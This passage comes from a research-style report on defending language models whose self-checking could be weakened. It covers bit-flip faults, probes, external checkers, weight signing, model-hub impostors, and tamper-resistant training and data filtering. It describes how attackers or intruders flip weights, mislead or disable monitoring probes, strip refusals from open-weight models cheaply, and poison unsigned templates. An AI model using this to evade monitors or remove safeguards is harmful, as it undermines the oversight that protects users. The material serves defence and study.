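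The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only how hard it is to reproduce three old faults, and an attacker who knew the defence would probably look for new ones. The tests also covered only 8-bit weights in the main multiplication layers. They left out the defence's own stored data and other parameters, such as those that normalise activations.

An existing rotation method, designed to compress models, did about as well as Rotated Robustness against random flips, and against chosen flips on five of the eight models. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from rotation in general. On an H200 GPU, Rotated Robustness needed less than 0.6% more storage. It made reading a prompt 5.2% to 14.1% slower and generating text 0.5% to 9.8% slower.

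Liu and Chen also tested RADAR, which stores short checksums of groups of weights. An attacker who knew its design needed two bit flips instead of one to evade it. Short checksums are good at detecting accidental changes, but detecting deliberate ones requires a cryptographic hash.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a way to find the damaged part of a model after a fault. If the host has no clean copy of the weights, the method slightly increases or decreases each layer block's contribution and measures how much the model's errors on test questions change. It identifies the damaged block by the model's unusual sensitivity to changes in that block. For a model with 32 blocks, the search takes 64 to 256 runs of the test set.

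Researchers flipped single bits in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, choosing bits that would do serious damage. Their method for locating the damaged block found the right one in all eight single-fault tests and raised no false alarm on an undamaged model. Switching off the damaged block raised the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. The larger model's score rose from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the fault. With a clean copy of the weights, they could restore the damaged ones and recover the full score.

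Those faults were so severe that any host would notice them. A change that reduced only self-checking might barely affect the model's answers to the test questions. Nobody tested an attacker who knew how the search worked. Switching off a whole block could also damage self-checking, and Karamat and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. A host should have a signed copy of its model anyway, and reloading it is a safer repair.

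### Monitoring with probes

A probe can monitor the activations for changes that leave the stored data intact. One kind estimates whether the answer is right, and another detects signs of interference. In Ferrara's experiments, probes detected changes that the models couldn't report.

A linear probe adds very little computation. For a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, less than a millionth of what the model does. Handling the probe's mistakes is a larger burden. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 800 wrong answers and 900 right ones. Rejecting every flagged answer would discard those 900 right answers, but sending all 1,700 to an external check would catch up to 80% of the errors while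 checking only 17% of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that probes work less well on unfamiliar material, so probes may also miss unfamiliar kinds of steering. A probe reads only certain layers and can miss a change made in a later one. An intruder who can alter the activations may also be able to alter what the probe reads, or switch it off. The probe studies were done in the laboratory, and none tested an adversary who was trying to fool the probe.

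A host could also steer a model towards more checking, much as Self-Guard does for safety checks, but an intruder who controlled the steering could reverse it.

### Checks outside the model

A program can test an answer without inspecting the model's internal state. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's coding task, an answer counted as correct only if it passed a set of tests, so those tests would have caught every answer that a bit flip changed from correct to wrong, even though the wrong answers looked ordinary. The trivia questions had no equivalent test.

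Proof checkers such as Lean give stronger assurance because they are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A tampered model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted unless the checker has a flaw. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because the model could give a valid proof of a different statement.

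Where no such program exists, a host can use a second model to check the output. Having the same instance recheck its own work is the weakest option, because any fault or steering still in force can affect the recheck too. A separately hosted model avoids that problem, but it may still share weights or context with the first.

A checker with the **same weights** as the first model tends to fail on the same questions, even if nobody has tampered with the weights. If someone altered them before the host copied them to its servers, every copy also has that fault. Suppose a checker normally misses 20 of every 100 wrong answers. If half of the wrong answers come from a weakness it shares with the first model, it might miss all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50, for a total of 60. Even a model from another developer may share some weaknesses if its training data was similar.

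**Shared context** can mislead even a sound checker. If the checker reads the same false document as the first model, it may confirm that model's mistake. The first model's reasoning can also mislead it, as happened when Cui and colleagues gave models an altered result. A host can reduce both risks by giving the checker only the question and the final answer and letting it find its own sources, but the checker then can't identify which step went wrong.

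The check should also run as the last step before the answer reaches the customer, on a system that an intruder in the serving software can't control. Otherwise the intruder could show the checker one answer and send the customer another. For code or formal proofs, customers can avoid this problem by running the check themselves.

Running a test usually takes little computation, and software developers already do it routinely. Asking a second model to solve the whole problem again roughly doubles the computation, so a host might reserve it for important answers or those a probe has flagged. No study described here suppressed a model's self-checking and then measured how many of the resulting errors an external check caught.

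### Which defences cover which adversaries

The table compares the defences for each position an adversary may hold. Someone who has a hosted model's weights is a threat mainly if the host loads a copy they have altered.

| Defence | Person who alters the weights before the host loads them | Intruder in the serving system | Tenant on the same hardware | User who only sends input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
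| Signed and hashed weights | Detects changes made after signing | Detects changed weights if the host repeats the check; misses steering | Detects flips in weights if the host repeats the check | No protection |
| Attested hardware | Helps if the approved software verifies the weights | Blocks access from the operating system if it works as designed; misses flaws in approved software | Not tested against Rowhammer | No protection |
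| Separate GPUs | No protection | No protection | Prevents the attack | No protection |
| KV cache checksums | No protection | Limited, since the intruder may replace the digest too | Detects flips before the next reuse | No protection |
| Multiplication checksums | No protection | Misses steering | Detect many large errors and few small ones | No protection |
| Rotated Robustness | No protection | Little, since the intruder can change many weights | Reduces damage from flips in most weights | No protection |
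| Restoring weights from a clean copy | Works if the clean copy predates the change | Repairs the weights but doesn't remove the intruder | Repairs flipped weights | No protection |
| Probes | May detect unusual activations or likely errors | May help, but the intruder can disable or mislead them | May detect large disturbances | May flag likely errors |
| External checks | Detect wrong answers where a good test exists | The same, if the check runs out of the intruder's reach | Detect wrong answers where a good test exists | The same, if the checker doesn't rely on the misleading text |

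## What can be defended once a model's weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop people from changing their copies. The developer can still sign the original, which helps others avoid altered copies. Developers can also train a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove, but researchers have generally been able to undo this protection with modest effort. Researchers have tested this protection on refusals and specialist knowledge, but not on self-checking.

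### Altering a copy and receiving an altered one

A person who alters their own copy of a model controls every check on it. They can skip signature verification and remove any probe or filter from the software around the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that safety classifiers in that software offer no protection once someone else runs the model. Self-checking seems to be spread over many parts of a general reasoning model, but this probably doesn't help much, because further training can change all the weights at once.

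A person who downloads a copy that someone else has altered has good reason to run the verification. Many users are in this position. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that uses it. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* mentions hospitals among the users.

### Who gains from altering a copy?

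Someone who weakens the self-checking in their own copy mostly gets a worse model. They might accept that to save computing time, but an adversary gains only if other people rely on the copy, for example to write software. Even then the gain is limited, because weaker checking lets more mistakes through without letting the adversary choose which ones. Malicious code hidden in a download gives an attacker far more control, which may be one reason why no public case of someone sabotaging a model's self-checking has turned up.

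The same problem seems more likely to arise by accident than on purpose. Someone could publish a copy of the model that reasons more briefly, or a compressed one that fits on a smaller machine, without measuring whether it still catches its errors. People who download it could then be using a model that misses more of its own mistakes.

Removing a safety check, by contrast, directly serves someone who has the weights and wants help with something the original model would refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a figure of about 7,000 in November 2025. The two counts may not cover the same tags, so they don't show a decline. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never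 say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that removing safeguards had recently become much easier and more popular.

These figures count labels and don't measure misuse. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for cyberattacks, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter. We also can't tell from the figures how many copies have weakened self-checking, because people who remove refusals often advertise it, whereas a saboteur would want to hide the change.

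### Checking where a download came from

People download models from impostors. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository* describes fake accounts in the names of companies such as Visa and SpaceX. One model, falsely attributed to the genetics company 23andMe, contained code that searched for passwords, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone spotted it. Hugging Face now scans uploads for malicious code and has verified the profiles of some large companies since 2022.

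A code scanner would not find weakened self-checking, because the change would be in the weights, which are only numbers. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signatures for this reason. A user with the developer's public key, or a digest from a trusted source, can confirm that the download matches the developer's release.

Verifying a signed model takes little time. The documentation of Sigstore's model-signing project reports 1.8 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model. That is much faster than the processor speeds Gan and Ghodsi report, so the time depends on the machine and the method. Adoption is uneven. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that promotes the OpenSSF standard, Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the standard alongside NVIDIA's catalogue. IBM signs its open Granite models but labels the feature experimental.

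Signing only the weights also leaves a model's templates and configuration files unprotected, and these affect how the model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) showed that an attacker could exploit this. It found that signing and verifying the whole release prevents its attack, but noted that open model hubs rarely do so. NVIDIA's signatures do cover the templates and configuration files.

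### What a signature leaves open

A signature identifies the publisher of a file but doesn't show that the file is sound. Anyone can sign an altered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The user has to know whose signature to expect and whether that publisher deserves trust.

Honest changes to a model, such as adapting it to a new task or compressing it, alter the digest just as sabotage does, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem a "verifiability gap". Compression is common because it saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. An internet draft by Sharif, which has no official standing, proposes that developers sign the compressed weights too.

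If the developer hasn't released a signed compressed version, the safest course is to download the signed original and compress it oneself. If the compression program always gives the same output, others can check a published copy by repeating the compression and comparing digests. Neither method would show whether compression had weakened the model's self-checking. Signed records of how a publisher made a model could help, and OpenSSF plans to add details such as the sources of training data to its format.

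### Training a model to keep its safeguards

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a safeguard survive changes to the weights. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training, measures how well the safeguard works afterwards, and adjusts the original weights to improve the result. In simplified form, the training minimises:

loss = L_useful(θ) + λ × L_safe(A(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_useful is low when the original model does ordinary tasks well, and L_safe is low when the attacked model still refuses harmful requests. The number λ sets how much L_safe counts relative to L_useful. The developer can simulate only some attacks, so the trained model may not withstand others.

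In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such defences work. (This is not the Hossain who led the study of corrupted KV caches.) They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and searched for the most damaging version of each kind. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous.

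Every model had a worst score above 0.74. Among the defended models, the best result came from TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. It lowered the worst score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also cut the untampered model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18%. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

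Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR reduced the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model, but it failed against the stronger version of the attack.

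Ordinary adaptation also weakened refusals, even when the training material was harmless. The CRL defence reduced this damage, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Tamper-resistant training may therefore do more to help people who adapt a model in good faith than to stop someone who means to remove its safeguards.

These results are consistent with an earlier review cited by Hossain and colleagues. It found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of further training (a step is one update of the weights), while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

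### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can remove the relevant text before training begins, instead of suppressing what the model has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. Their program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of them to a classifier, which kept those it judged acceptable. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

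The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, knew much less about the removed subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that a filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to look up what it never learned.

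Ten thousand steps is a small obstacle, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse this safeguard for under $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree, and expect the data to be harder to obtain. The dataset and tests behind their own experiments cost over $200,000 to make.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This lowered performance on viral proteins and left other performance almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

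Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more thorough by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless test subject. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little the filtered models had learned, but not how much work it would take to teach them afterwards.

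Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that work. They also added a second step to filtering, in which the training makes the model actively worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are:

ordinary: θ ← θ − η × ∇L_kept

suppression: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L_removed

L measures how badly the model predicts the text, ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that would increase L fastest, and η sets the size of the update. The minus sign makes the model better at predicting the text the developer kept, and the plus sign makes it worse at predicting the removed text. The number c sets the strength of the suppression, which happened once every 50 ordinary steps.

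The table shows how much medical text it took to bring filtered models with about 1 billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

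Suppression during training was clearly the most durable, and its advantage over document filtering grew with the size of the model. But undoing the protection took only about one ten-thousandth as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens the developers used to train these models. The comparison was based on how well a model predicted medical articles. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer test. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medical knowledge and models of up to about 1 billion weights, and their results are too recent for anyone else to have repeated.

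### Would these methods protect self-checking?

None of these studies measured self-checking. *TamperBench* measured refusals, and the filtering studies measured knowledge of a subject.

Filtering is poorly suited to protecting self-checking because it works by keeping something out of a model, and the developer wants self-checking to stay. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Self-checking seems more like one of these tendencies.

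Tamper-resistant training could in principle be adapted to protect self-checking by replacing L_safe with a measure of how often the altered model fails to correct its errors. Its record in protecting refusals gives little reason to expect it to stop a determined attacker. TAR also reduces ordinary accuracy, which would be especially unwelcome in a method meant to keep answers correct. Preventing accidental loss of self-checking looks more realistic, but researchers would first have to measure how much of it ordinary adaptation and compression remove.

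### Could a test reveal a copy that checks less?

A user could compare a suspect copy with the signed original on the same kind of problems. The difficulty is that turning down self-checking may lower ordinary scores by only a few points. A standard formula gives the approximate number of problems each model must attempt:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies the formula to two invented examples.

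| Test | Original | Altered copy | Problems for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems answered correctly | 90% | 88% | about 3,800 |
| Planted errors corrected | 40% | 20% | about 80 |

Planted errors exaggerate how much checking matters in everyday use, but that helps here because they make a loss of checking easier to see. Open weights also help, because a user who runs the model can insert errors into its reasoning, which the interfaces of closed models generally don't allow. The two models being compared need the same scoring rules.

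A test like this is most useful for adapted and compressed copies, because a user who wants the unchanged original can verify its signature. It would catch a general loss of checking, whether deliberate or accidental, but might miss one limited to subjects or situations the test left out. Models also often fail to correct their own errors even when they can correct planted ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee good checking in use. For important work, the user still needs an external check of the answers.

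### The case for open weights

Almost everything known about how self-checking works comes from open-weight models. Researchers needed the weights to switch off attention heads, train probes and steer activations. Someone who can only query a model could notice that it makes more mistakes, but would struggle to find the cause or test a repair. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how the missing knowledge affects a model's internals.

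According to a 2024 report by the US agency NTIA, open weights also let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and allow people to use a model without sharing their data. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records on its own machines, though it then has to verify the model itself. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that preventing a concentration of power is the clearest reason for open models, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

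The same article reports Anthropic's argument that GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the concern is sound. A company can screen requests to a model it hosts and close a customer's account, but it can't do either once people have their own copies.

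This argument is serious for safety checks, because removing them helps people who intend harm. It is much weaker for self-checking, because someone who has the weights gains little by removing it, and outside researchers need the weights to study it. Publication does make repairs harder to spread, because a developer who discovers that a model checks its work badly can release a better version but can't replace the copies people already have.
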